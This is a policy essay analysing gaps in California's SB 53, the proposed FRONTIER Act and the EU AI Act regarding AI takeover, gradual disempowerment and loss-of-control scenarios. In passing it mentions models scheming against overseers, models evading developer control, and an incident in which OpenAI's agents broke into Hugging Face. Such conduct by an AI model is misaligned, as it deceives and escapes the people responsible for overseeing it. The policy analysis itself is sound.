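California legislators had text that covered schemes, human-directed cyberattacks and losses of model weights that caused no harm, but they deleted it before passing the law. This is good evidence that they left those scenarios out by choice. It is much harder to find a scenario that they left out because regulating it would have been unlawful or impossible.

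The committee accepted a few practical limits. Its July amendments limited the shutdown disclosure requirement to models that a company still controlled, because a company can't switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The committee also postponed audits because there were too few qualified auditors. The trade groups argued that a developer can't report incidents in systems that someone else runs. That is fair for a downloaded model, but it doesn't justify a harm condition for tests inside the developer's own company. Neither of the committee's SB 53 analyses says that the state lacked the power to cover monoculture, a takeover by insiders or a slow handover.

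The drafters did not explain why they omitted most of those scenarios. They may have thought that banking regulators or criminal law already dealt with a given scenario, or that the bill itself covered it, as the phrase "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" arguably covers a secretly loyal model. They may also have wanted to include it but known that they would lose the vote, or they may never have thought of it.

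The documents are also less reliable than they look. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes the September version, but it reprints a statement from Wiener's office that the attorney general could adjust which companies the bill covered, a power the September amendments had removed. The bill was amended into its final form on September 5, and the committee heard it on September 11. The committee warned in its September analysis that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. People could also easily have missed the effect of a small edit.

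Human-directed hacking may be an example. At the September hearing, Wiener listed the harms he had in mind, among them models that "make it easier to shut down the banking system or the electric grid". He had defended SB 1047 to KQED in similar terms, as a bill about models that help people do such things. But the version of SB 53 before the committee no longer counted help to a human attacker, because somebody had deliberately deleted the words about assistance. Wiener, who wrote the bill, may have been speaking loosely, or he may not have seen how much the edit removed.

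The exclusion for military use was deliberate, but the record does not explain the reasons for it. The committee's analyses mention in a footnote that the International AI Safety Report leaves out lethal autonomous weapons because they are typically narrow systems built for that purpose. That might be a reason to leave such weapons out of a law on general-purpose models, but it does not explain an exclusion for all lawful activity of the federal government.

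Drafters gave a little attention to harm from several companies' models, at least when deciding whom to hold responsible. SB 1047's exclusion for combined software expressly mentioned "other models". SB 53's version leaves those words out, and no document explains whether the omission was meant to change anything.

The slow handover of decisions is the danger most likely to have gone unnoticed by everyone in the process. The Senate's floor analysis contrasts the good and bad things a frontier model might do, and it lists automating government functions among the good. But someone may have noticed the danger, because Newsom had raised "critical decision-making" a year earlier and *Gradual Disempowerment* had been public since January 2025. A harm could also be noticed and still left out. Wiener told the hearing that chatbots had encouraged children to kill themselves, called this catastrophic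 for the families, and said that it "may or may not fall into the definitions in this bill".

### The case for starting narrow

Wiener called SB 53 a "light touch" bill that would make companies keep promises they had already made. He argued that it would protect innovation because a disaster in an unregulated industry would bring a much harsher reaction. He would have preferred one federal law, but Congress had never passed even a basic data privacy law, and he wasn't going to wait for Congress to act. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it required disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047.

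The best evidence for this strategy is that SB 1047, which covered more scenarios, never became law, while SB 53 passed and two other large states followed it within a year. The governor might not have signed SB 53 if its definition had been broader, and developers would then have had no state duty to publish anything about catastrophic risk.

That argument justifies some compromise, but it doesn't show that each concession was needed. Keeping "scheme, or course of conduct" would have added very little work for a careful company, which would have tested for the same dangerous abilities anyway. Removing the duty to report harmless incidents may have mattered more to the companies, because such reports can be frequent and embarrassing. Nobody outside the negotiations can say which of these provisions Newsom or the trade groups would have accepted.

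The sponsors also wrote that SB 53 aims to "address and gather more evidence about" hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, according to the floor analysis. The act collects evidence mainly about the risks it already covers, which weakens the otherwise reasonable plan of starting with three risks and adding others as evidence arrives. For example, a developer doesn't have to tell California how many agencies have stopped checking its model's decisions. Earlier drafts had the same flaw. SB 1047 and the July version of SB 53 both let officials change which models or companies the law covered, but not which harms.

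## Legal limits on regulating diffuse and structural harm

California could lawfully have covered most of the scenarios that SB 53 misses. But a state has little power over the federal government, and American courts have become suspicious of laws that make companies publish their views on political questions. The EU also faces legal limits, mostly concerning national security and the purpose of market regulation.

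### State rules for the federal government

A state can't regulate the federal government directly. The principle goes back to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank. A state law requiring the army to keep a human in charge of its AI would be void.

States have more power over the federal government's suppliers than over the government itself, as long as they don't single those suppliers out. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contract workers at a nuclear site to claim compensation for illness, because other employers didn't face the same costs. Even a neutral rule can be invalid if it lets a state second-guess a federal decision. In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Court threw out a contractor's conviction for building at an air force base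 without a state licence, because federal officials had already found the company fit for the job.

Courts can strike down disclosure laws too. California required insurers to disclose policies that they or their affiliates had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement because it interfered with the president's diplomacy.

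SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity is still broader than these cases require. Under them, California could not make a developer get state approval of its safety assessment before supplying the army, but it could probably require the assessment. Congress could also override state AI laws altogether.

### Making companies give opinions

When a government orders a company to publish something, American courts treat the order as a regulation of speech. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that a court might apply:

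- strict scrutiny, the default when a law dictates what somebody must say, which requires narrow tailoring to a compelling interest and which laws rarely survive;
- intermediate scrutiny, for commercial speech, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary;
- a relaxed test for "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial information, which most disclosure laws pass.

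Which test a court applies often determines the outcome. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, has applied strict scrutiny in several recent cases.

In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit reviewed a California law that somewhat resembles a frontier AI statute. The law required online businesses to assess whether a new service might expose children to harmful content before launching it, and to plan how to reduce the risk. The court blocked this requirement because a company can't do the assessment without giving its opinion on which content is harmful. California pointed out that the reports were confidential, but the court said the First Amendment can apply even if only the government reads them. That reasoning could also apply to the confidential summaries of internal-use risk under SB 53.

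But the court left room for other risk reports, writing that a duty to measure and disclose certain risks from a company's services "might not create a problem". At the time, 18 of the 20 state consumer privacy laws required some kind of risk assessment, according to the National Law Review.

A few weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A company could answer that it had no definition, but the court thought that even this answer revealed a "policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*).

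The newest ruling, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez* (November 9, 2026), is about climate disclosure, but it is the best guide to what a wider AI law could require. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), a divided Ninth Circuit panel let California keep requiring large companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because investors can use these facts. The state probably can't make them report emissions by their suppliers and customers, which the court called "diffuse third-party conduct".

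The court also found it probably unconstitutional to require the third kind, a report on the financial risks of climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the report would have required companies to predict future laws and lawsuits and judge how climate change should affect their strategy.

AI has close equivalents of all three. A state could probably require a developer to publish how many hospitals it supplies and whether it releases updates in stages. How carefully those hospitals check the model's answers is mostly a fact about the hospitals rather than the developer. A report on what AI might do to democracy would closely resemble the climate forecasts.

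California's evidence also influenced the court. The court credited studies in which mandatory reporting cut companies' own emissions by about 7–8%, but the state had no similar evidence for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain. The state would struggle to find such studies for AI, because SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months.

Disagreement among experts makes a disclosure law harder to defend. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down cancer warnings about acrylamide and glyphosate because the scientific debate made them controversial. Researchers disagree far more about gradual disempowerment than about either chemical.

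The climate ruling might endanger SB 53 even in its current form, because summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments also contain predictions. California could answer that these predictions concern the developer's own product and rest largely on tests, and that opposition to nerve gas is not politically controversial. This answer is good for weapons but weaker for loss of control.

A more direct test is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny and refused to block the law, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. xAI has appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad ruling for xAI could threaten the transparency rules in all three state acts, although a lawyer on California's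 side expects the state to win. A Ninth Circuit ruling would not bind federal courts in New York or Illinois, which are in other circuits.

All of these rulings are preliminary. If they hold, laws that regulate conduct may be more likely to survive a legal challenge than laws that require disclosure. The climate panel suggested that California could regulate emissions instead. By the same logic, a rule that two people must approve any change to a model's weights seems more likely to survive than a duty to write about concentration of power.

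### Vague duties

A law must also give people fair notice of what it requires. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), the Ninth Circuit returned to the children's law, which barred companies from using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's health or well-being. The court found the phrase too vague because it could cover anything from financial exploitation to lost sleep or hurt feelings. The ban applied only if the company knew or had reason to know of the harm, but the law was still too vague because the company couldn't tell what counted as harm.

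SB 53's casualty threshold looks better in this light because it gives companies a definite number, 50. SB 1047's category of "other grave harms" might well have failed a vagueness challenge. But courts don't demand perfect precision. Judge Bernal rejected xAI's argument that the word "dataset" was too vague, according to AI Law Wiki's *xAI v Bonta California AI Transparency Ruling 2026* (2026).

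Drafters can usually fix vagueness with definitions, but precise definitions leave things out, and such omissions caused many of the gaps in the frontier statutes.

### Effects in other states

California bans the sale of pork from pigs raised in very cramped conditions. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and import nearly all of it, so farmers elsewhere bear most of the cost. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld the ban anyway. The Constitution's commerce clause stops a state from favouring its own businesses over outsiders, but an even-handed law isn't invalid just because it affects people in other states. Most of the justices still thought a court could strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeded its local benefits, though such challenges rarely succeed.

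New York and Illinois could therefore demand the same reports from a Californian developer as from a local one. The safest clause would apply to models used in the state, since the pork law applied to meat sold in California. Business groups raised the same objection to California's climate laws, but the district court narrowed that case to the free speech claims, according to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins SB 261's Climate-Related Risk Reporting Requirements*. Of the constitutional objections to a wider AI law, the one about out-of-state developers looks the weakest.

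### What the EU has power to do

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Changing that would take a treaty amendment ratified by every member state. But the article limits the EU's power over governments more than its power over companies. In *Privacy International* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU privacy law applied when Britain made telecoms companies hand customers' data to its intelligence agencies in bulk. The EU could therefore expressly require a provider to assess military misuse of a model that it also sells to civilians, though it could hardly tell a defence ministry how to use the model.

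Most of the AI Act rests on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules so that the single market works better. The article does not give the EU a general power to prevent harm. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because banning advertisements on ashtrays and parasols did not help trade between member states. The court upheld later tobacco laws because their drafters had tied them more closely to trade.

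Article 114 can easily support a common rule on how providers test their models. It would be a poor basis for requiring every housing agency in Europe to keep enough staff to work without AI, because that requirement concerns how member states run their own administrations.

EU laws must also be proportionate, meaning no more burdensome than their purpose requires. In 2014 the Court of Justice annulled, on this ground, a law that made telecoms companies store data about nearly everyone. But duties based on how many people a service reaches can evidently be proportionate, since in November 2025 the EU's General Court rejected Amazon's challenge to the extra duties it faces under the Digital Services Act, and accepted that very large platforms may pose systemic risks.

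The Code of Practice applies some proportionality by matching the depth of an assessment to the size of the risk. It also includes a precautionary principle, under which providers should project current adoption rates forward when identifying systemic risks. Projecting forward suits the gradual handover of decisions to AI, because no single year of it looks dangerous.

The AI Act's requirement that a systemic risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities is a bigger obstacle than any of these principles. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs call this requirement the core of the definition of systemic risk and ask the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks that meet it. Because the requirement is in the Act rather than the treaties, an ordinary amendment could remove it. The Parliament and the member states amended other parts of the Act this way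 in 2026.

### Many causes, many victims

Proving who caused a diffuse harm would be difficult under any constitution. If models from forty companies each take over a few public decisions, nobody can prove which company caused the legislature to lose control. But a state has to prove cause only if it wants to punish or compensate for the result. It can penalize a company for failing to file a report without proving any harm, and the frontier statutes already allow this.

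Victims of thinly spread harm often can't sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and other criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them seek damages for this, because the agency hadn't sent the others' reports to other businesses. In Europe, the Court of Justice rejected a case in 2021 that families from several countries had brought over the EU's climate targets. It reasoned that people must show that a law affects them individually, and climate change affects everyone.

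A plaintiff who claimed that AI had weakened democracy would probably do no better in either court. But an attorney general or the Commission can enforce a statute without having been harmed, so this is mainly a problem for private lawsuits.

Diffuse and structural harms are harder to address with a duty that one company can meet. A single developer can't keep a democracy healthy, and if it refuses to supply an agency, a rival probably will.

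### A duty to assess risks to democratic control

Suppose a state legislator wants to cover both the bloodless takeover and the slow handover of decisions. Her first draft might read:

> A large frontier developer shall assess the risk that its frontier models will weaken democratic control of public institutions, publish the results, and reduce any material risk.

A clause requiring developers to publish an opinion on "democratic control" would probably not survive a court challenge in California. The term has no agreed meaning. One developer might think an agency with fewer staff and faster decisions serves voters better, while another might think the opposite, and both would have to publish their view. A court that applied strict scrutiny would ask why the state couldn't study its own institutions.

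Her second draft could take up that suggestion:

> A large frontier developer that knowingly supplies a frontier model to a state or local agency shall publish each year which agencies it supplies, whether anyone outside an agency can override the agency's instructions to the model, and how often, in a test set by the state, the model stopped when an authorised official ordered it to. Each agency shall publish each year how many decisions on benefits, licences and inspections a model made or recommended, how many of these a person changed, and how long the agency could operate without the model.

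| Limit | First draft | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Federal supremacy | Could interfere with what federal agencies buy | Covers only state and local agencies |
| Compelled speech | Demands an opinion on a political question | Asks developers for facts about their own products, and public bodies for the rest |
| Vagueness | Very likely too vague | Needs definitions of a few terms, such as "decision" |
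| Interstate commerce | Probably no problem | Probably no problem |
| EU powers, if the EU copied it | Fits the market basis if limited to risks from models; proportionality depends on the burden | The developer's half fits; the agencies' half is mostly for member states |
| EU definition of systemic risk | Only if the risk is specific to advanced capabilities | Would need its own provision in the Act |
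| Proof of cause | Needed to show that a model creates the risk | Not needed |
| A duty one company can meet | Only in part | Yes |

The second draft would catch the chief executive in the bloodless takeover scenario if he used the override in his company's contracts, because the company would have to publish the override's existence or break the law by hiding it. The draft would also show the housing agency's dependence growing each year, but it would not reveal a secret loyalty.

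The drawback is that nobody has to say whether democracy is in danger. The state would have to judge that from the figures, perhaps through an auditor or a university. It can publish any opinion it likes because the First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech. But in the housing example, the model writes the agency's reports by 2035, so somebody outside the agency would have to check the figures.

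The free-speech barrier is largely American, and Europe's Code already comes close to the first draft by requiring signatories to consider risks to democratic processes.

### Smog, banks, mergers and pills

Governments have long regulated harms with many causes. American air pollution law starts with a federal limit on how much of a pollutant the air may contain. When wind carried pollution between states, the Environmental Protection Agency first excused any state that contributed less than 1% of the limit in downwind areas. It then required the others to make the cuts they could achieve below a certain cost per ton. This method required no proof that a particular polluter had made a particular person ill, and the Supreme Court upheld it in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation* (2014).

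The method works because officials can measure the total and have a rule for dividing it. A state could use the same method for AI fraud or for the number of trading agents in one market, but it has no way to measure democratic control.

An international committee of bank supervisors scores the largest banks on their size, links to other firms, complexity, cross-border business and how hard they would be to replace. Banks with high scores must hold extra capital. Regulators do this without trying to predict which bank will start the next crisis. The duty is clear, and each bank can meet it alone. Supervisors already had the banks' accounts and the power to enforce the duty.

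The EU's rules for critical technology suppliers suggest that this is a good model for monoculture, but the scores have to be defensible. In 2016 a federal judge cancelled the insurer MetLife's designation as systemically important, partly because officials hadn't assessed how likely the company was to get into financial trouble or what the designation would cost it.

Merger law deals with harm that hasn't happened yet. The Clayton Act forbids mergers whose effect "may be" to lessen competition substantially. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the Supreme Court presumed that a merger was unlawful if it produced a firm with at least 30% of a concentrated market, unless the firms could show otherwise. Officials can measure market shares reasonably well and can step in before the companies combine.

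A merger filing gives regulators an occasion for review. No comparable event occurs when a company's model simply becomes popular, or when a society slowly hands over its decisions to AI. But an agency usually signs a contract before it lets a model decide anything, and a state could use that contract to trigger a review.

Market-share liability is the least useful of these precedents. Many companies sold DES, a drug for pregnant women that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, the daughters often couldn't find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let them sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market, with each paying in proportion to its sales. New York's highest court adopted a version of this rule in 1989, but Illinois's rejected it in 1990.

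The market-share rule made sense because the pills were essentially identical. AI models behave differently from one another, and records often show which one an organisation used. The usual difficulty is proving that the model caused the harm, and market shares don't help prove that.

### Which gaps could a legislature close?

| Scenario | Main obstacle to covering it |
|---|---|
| Insiders seizing power | Drafting. Rules on who may change or use a model are ordinary business regulation |
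| Military use | A real barrier for federal decisions in the US and for national defence in the EU, but not for most duties on developers |
| Several developers' systems interacting | Difficult drafting, mainly a fair way to divide responsibility |
| One model failing everywhere | Drafting in the states; in the EU, an amendment to the definition of systemic risk or a separate law on critical suppliers |
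| Many small harms | Drafting, mainly a rule for adding incidents together |
| Gradual handover | A real barrier in the US to making companies publish forecasts about society, but not to limits on delegation |

The gradual handover is the hardest scenario to regulate through AI companies, but a state can regulate its own agencies instead. The legislature in the housing example could order the agency to keep enough trained staff to run the scheme by hand for a month, and could fund those positions. No developer would have a plausible free-speech objection. The legislature would need to act by about 2031, while the agency still employs people who remember how to do the work.

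## Bills and amendments that would widen the laws

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law, but members of both parties have proposed several. The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which uses the states' definition of catastrophic risk with a few changes. It would require much more of developers than state laws do, but it would still not cover most of the scenarios that state laws miss.

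### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. On July 23, they introduced its core rules on frontier models as a separate bill, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the bill's number as H.R. 9925.

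The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would divide frontier developers into three tiers. All of them would publish transparency reports and report incidents. "Large" developers, which over three years have spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million, would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor each year to check that they follow it. "Very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue, would need a government-licensed organisation to assess whether the framework is good enough. That assessment goes further than Illinois's audit, which only checks compliance.

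The bill also removes the injury condition from two of SB 53's four reporting triggers, tampering with model weights and loss of control. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in within 72 hours of realising that its own agents were responsible. An engineer's secret edit to a model's weights would be reportable even if it harmed nobody, though a chief executive could still say he had authorised his own edit. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", so companies could dispute whether it covers smaller cases, such as an agent that ignores one instruction.

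Another small change partly closes the gap for hacking under human direction. The FRONTIER Act adds "cyber weapon" to the list of weapons for which a model's help counts even under human supervision. If a hacker used a model to write software that shuts down a power grid, the model's help would count unless the same help was publicly available. But the bill doesn't define "cyber weapon", so help with only guessing passwords might not count.

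### The power to suspend a model

The largest addition would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". No state official has this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making a new finding. A company that disobeyed would face a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who disobeyed wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

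The word "imminent" may limit this power less than it seems to. The bill defines the term as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, that covers a material risk that exists today, even if the disaster might be years away. A court would probably expect more urgency, since the section is about emergencies.

The government could also abuse the power. The Secretary works for the president, and courts could not review a provisional order until a final order was issued, except on constitutional grounds, so a judge might never review a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days. After the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, a developer could reasonably fear that the government would use an order to punish it for refusing a demand.

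The bill has some protections against this. The developer could ask for a hearing and get a decision within 30 days, and the Secretary would have to send each order to Congress within three days. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That rule would not have stopped the Pentagon from designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, because the Pentagon gave other reasons for doing so.

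### What the bill still misses

The audits, the framework and the suspension power all depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, so they cover almost nothing outside that definition.

| Scenario | Covered by the FRONTIER Act? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| A chief executive takes over a state's agencies without violence | No | No casualties or lost property |
| A commander lawfully uses AI-controlled drones | No | Exclusion for lawful federal activity |
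| Three developers' trading agents cause a stock market crash | No | Selling shares isn't listed conduct |
| A faulty update gives 60 patients the wrong dose | Probably not | A mistake isn't listed conduct, unless it counts as evading control |
| 100,000 unrelated frauds take $50,000 each | No | No single incident |
| A housing agency slowly hands its decisions to a model | No | No casualties or lost property |

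The bill covers scattered injuries slightly less well than the state laws do. It has a comma before "arising from a single incident" and they don't, so a hundred unrelated attacks that each injured 40 people would be even harder to cover under the bill.

The bill also requires the largest developers to have safeguards good enough that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk. It doesn't limit which benefits count, but the only harms that count are those that fit its definition of catastrophic risk. If a model made a thousand public agencies faster, the assessor could count the time saved as a benefit but could not count the loss of democratic control as a harm.

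An amendment might change the FRONTIER Act before a vote. In August, Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that after the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted to add language on containing models. The addition would strengthen the part of the bill that already works best.

### What would happen to the state laws

The bill would also displace, or preempt, parts of the state laws. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, related outside audits, or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* names California's, New York's and Illinois's frontier statutes as examples of what the clause targets. This suggests that existing duties would not survive, despite the word "new".

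Because the first two areas are tied to the narrow definition of catastrophic risk, states could apparently still make rules about many of the scenarios that the definition misses. For example, a state could require a developer to disclose how many hospitals use its model. It could also require two people to approve any change to a model's weights, since that is not a rule about disclosure, audits or incident reports. The bill expressly lets states decide how their own governments buy and use AI, so a legislature could still order the housing agency to keep enough trained staff.

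The ban on state incident reporting is much broader, covering "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" whether or not they could lead to a catastrophe. Unless an exception applied, such as the one for laws protecting children, a state probably could not make developers report near misses between different companies' agents, or repeated failures that each harm one user. States would lose one of the most useful tools against harm that accumulates.

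The June draft would have displaced, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call also reported that a document from Trahan's office said California's law on training-data summaries would be among them. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no end date, but it would probably not displace that law, because the summaries aren't about catastrophic risk.

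Supporters of preemption want companies to follow one set of rules. The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. But broad preemption has been unpopular in Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes.

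Some people who want federal rules object to preempting state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought its preemption made it harmful overall. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticises the bill's preemption clause and its lack of a route for whistleblowers. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive preemption, since they aren't about a developer's disclosures, audits or incident reports.

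The FRONTIER Act is stronger than the state laws in most respects, so replacing them would lose little at first. The larger loss would come later, if a state wanted to respond to a new kind of incident and had to wait for Congress. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed.

### Other proposals in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The bill's list of adverse outcomes is much wider than the FRONTIER Act's and includes loss of control, "scheming" (a model deceiving its overseers), and significant erosion of civil liberties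 or economic competition.

As written, this list covers mass surveillance, price-fixing by AI agents and perhaps a bloodless takeover. But laboratory tests before release work better for some of these dangers than for others. Testers can look for signs of scheming in one model, but they would find it much harder to predict whether thousands of businesses will use the model in a way that weakens competition. If a chief executive used an unreleased model to plan a takeover, that model might never be tested.

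Senate leaders were working on another bill in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report that the bill would create a duty of care requiring companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block the release of some unsafe models, and it would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text by September 14, so people outside the talks could not tell which harms would count as catastrophic. Ted Cruz, one of the negotiators, mentioned biological and nuclear threats, which the state laws already cover.

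A House bill introduced after the Hugging Face break-in would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This power would help in a given scenario only if the bill counted that scenario as a risk.

None of these proposals is close to becoming law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill Congress hasn't passed expires when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

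Trahan is preparing a new version of the FRONTIER Act. She published a summary on November 19 and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Democrats plan many AI bills once they control Congress (Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026)), but in June they were divided between compromise and sweeping regulation (Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026)). President Trump could veto whatever they pass. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a post from the libertarian Cato Institute, presents the veto threat as an opportunity for light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

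### Keeping the laws up to date

A narrow definition would matter less if officials could widen it when new evidence appeared. In the United States, they mostly can't.

| Law | What officials can do | Can they add a new kind of catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Recommend new definitions of frontier model and developer every year | No, and the yearly review doesn't have to consider the question |
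| FRONTIER Act | Raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending; update the rules for frameworks | No |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Change the computing threshold in either direction; review the Code | Yes, within the Act's definition of systemic risk |

The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the coverage thresholds but never lower them. Increases could make sense because, as computing gets cheaper, more ordinary companies will train models above today's threshold, and some of those models may no longer be unusually dangerous. But developers are also learning to get the same ability from less computing. If a model trained with half the threshold amount could help someone make a pathogen, the Under Secretary could not bring it under the law. The Under Secretary would have to consider such efficiency gains, but could respond only by covering fewer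 models.

She would have more freedom over safety frameworks, because she would set their minimum requirements and review those every year. She could require better tests for loss of control, but not a plan for a faulty update in hospitals, because the bill defines a framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks.

Europe's approach is more flexible because the Code's list of risks is open-ended. A provider must consider a newly discovered danger even if nobody has amended the Code, and the AI Office can encourage revisions as the evidence changes. But the provider still makes the initial decision about whether the danger is systemic.

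### Four ways to reach more scenarios

Legislators who want to cover more scenarios have four main choices, which they can combine.

| Choice | What it could reach | How clear it would be |
|---|---|---|
| A longer list of conduct | Hacking under human direction, fatal medical errors, a deadly blackout caused by several developers' agents | Clear |
| A catch-all for other grave harms | All of these, and perhaps a bloodless takeover | Unclear unless the law gives examples |
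| A general duty of care | Depends on which harms and victims the duty covers | Unclear until courts have decided some cases |
| Separate laws on power, markets and the military | Potentially every scenario, one law at a time | Clear within each law |

The simplest change is to add to the list of dangers a law covers. If a legislature added "a malfunction that causes death or serious injury", the 60 overdoses would count. The main argument for lists is that developers would know what to test for, though critics can object that lawmakers can only list dangers they have already thought of, which is the main argument against them. The California trade groups also argued, fairly, that a loosely worded entry can cover ordinary software.

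Adding to the list of conduct would not bring every scenario under the laws. Listing "taking control of a government" would not cover the bloodless takeover, because the takeover would still not meet the requirement for casualties or property loss. The 100,000 frauds already involve listed conduct, but covering them would require a rule for adding incidents together.

A catch-all like the one in SB 1047 would cover dangers that nobody has predicted, but companies can fairly object that it is too vague. Congress could reduce this problem by letting an agency add harms through regulation, after public comment and before any duty applied. This would be slower than a pure catch-all, and an agency that answers to the president would be unlikely to add presidential abuse of power.

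A duty of care goes further than a reporting duty because it requires a company to prevent harm as well as report on it. Which harms it covers depends on the wording. If the Senate bill borrowed the states' definition, the duty would cover no new scenarios. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn is broader and would require developers to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users", according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. That would cover a person whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself, but probably not someone who loses her savings to a criminal using a chatbot, because she isn't the user.

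Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) explains that Blackburn's draft would move AI regulation towards product liability, the law on harm from defective products. Supporters can argue that liability gives companies a reason to reduce dangers that no official has listed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that liability for severe harm would have to be the backstop under a proposal in which a government agency would test models before release but could not block them. Developers could release a model anyway if the agency missed its deadline. But under liability law, a company might not learn what "reasonable" care means until a court had ruled against it, and liability works badly when nobody can trace the harm to one model.

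Separate laws would let people who understand each problem regulate it. Financial supervisors could regulate trading agents and critical suppliers, and rules on government purchasing could stop an AI company from keeping control of the models it sells to a state. Each law could use its own test of harm, so a law on elections would not need a threshold of 50 casualties. But legislators would have to win many arguments instead of one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* warns that disagreements over definitions and scope, which can seem like small details, have often blocked legislation. Companies would also face more regulators, and a danger that fell between two laws might be no regulator's responsibility.

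The most practical approach is probably to add a few provisions to the frontier statutes and cover the remaining scenarios in separate laws. The new provisions would cover fatal malfunctions and AI help with any serious cyberattack, and would add up the harm caused by the same defect. A developer that already tests its models carefully would have little more to do. Insider takeovers, dependence on one supplier and the slow handover of decisions to AI need rules about contracts, backups and staffing, which don't fit well in a law about dangerous model capabilities.

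Military use of AI also needs its own law, and in the United States only Congress can write one that binds the federal government. Congress could require the Pentagon to assess how its AI systems might fail or be misused, and to send the results to committees that can read classified material. It could add this requirement to the defence authorisation act, which it has passed every year for more than six decades, without waiting for a general AI bill.
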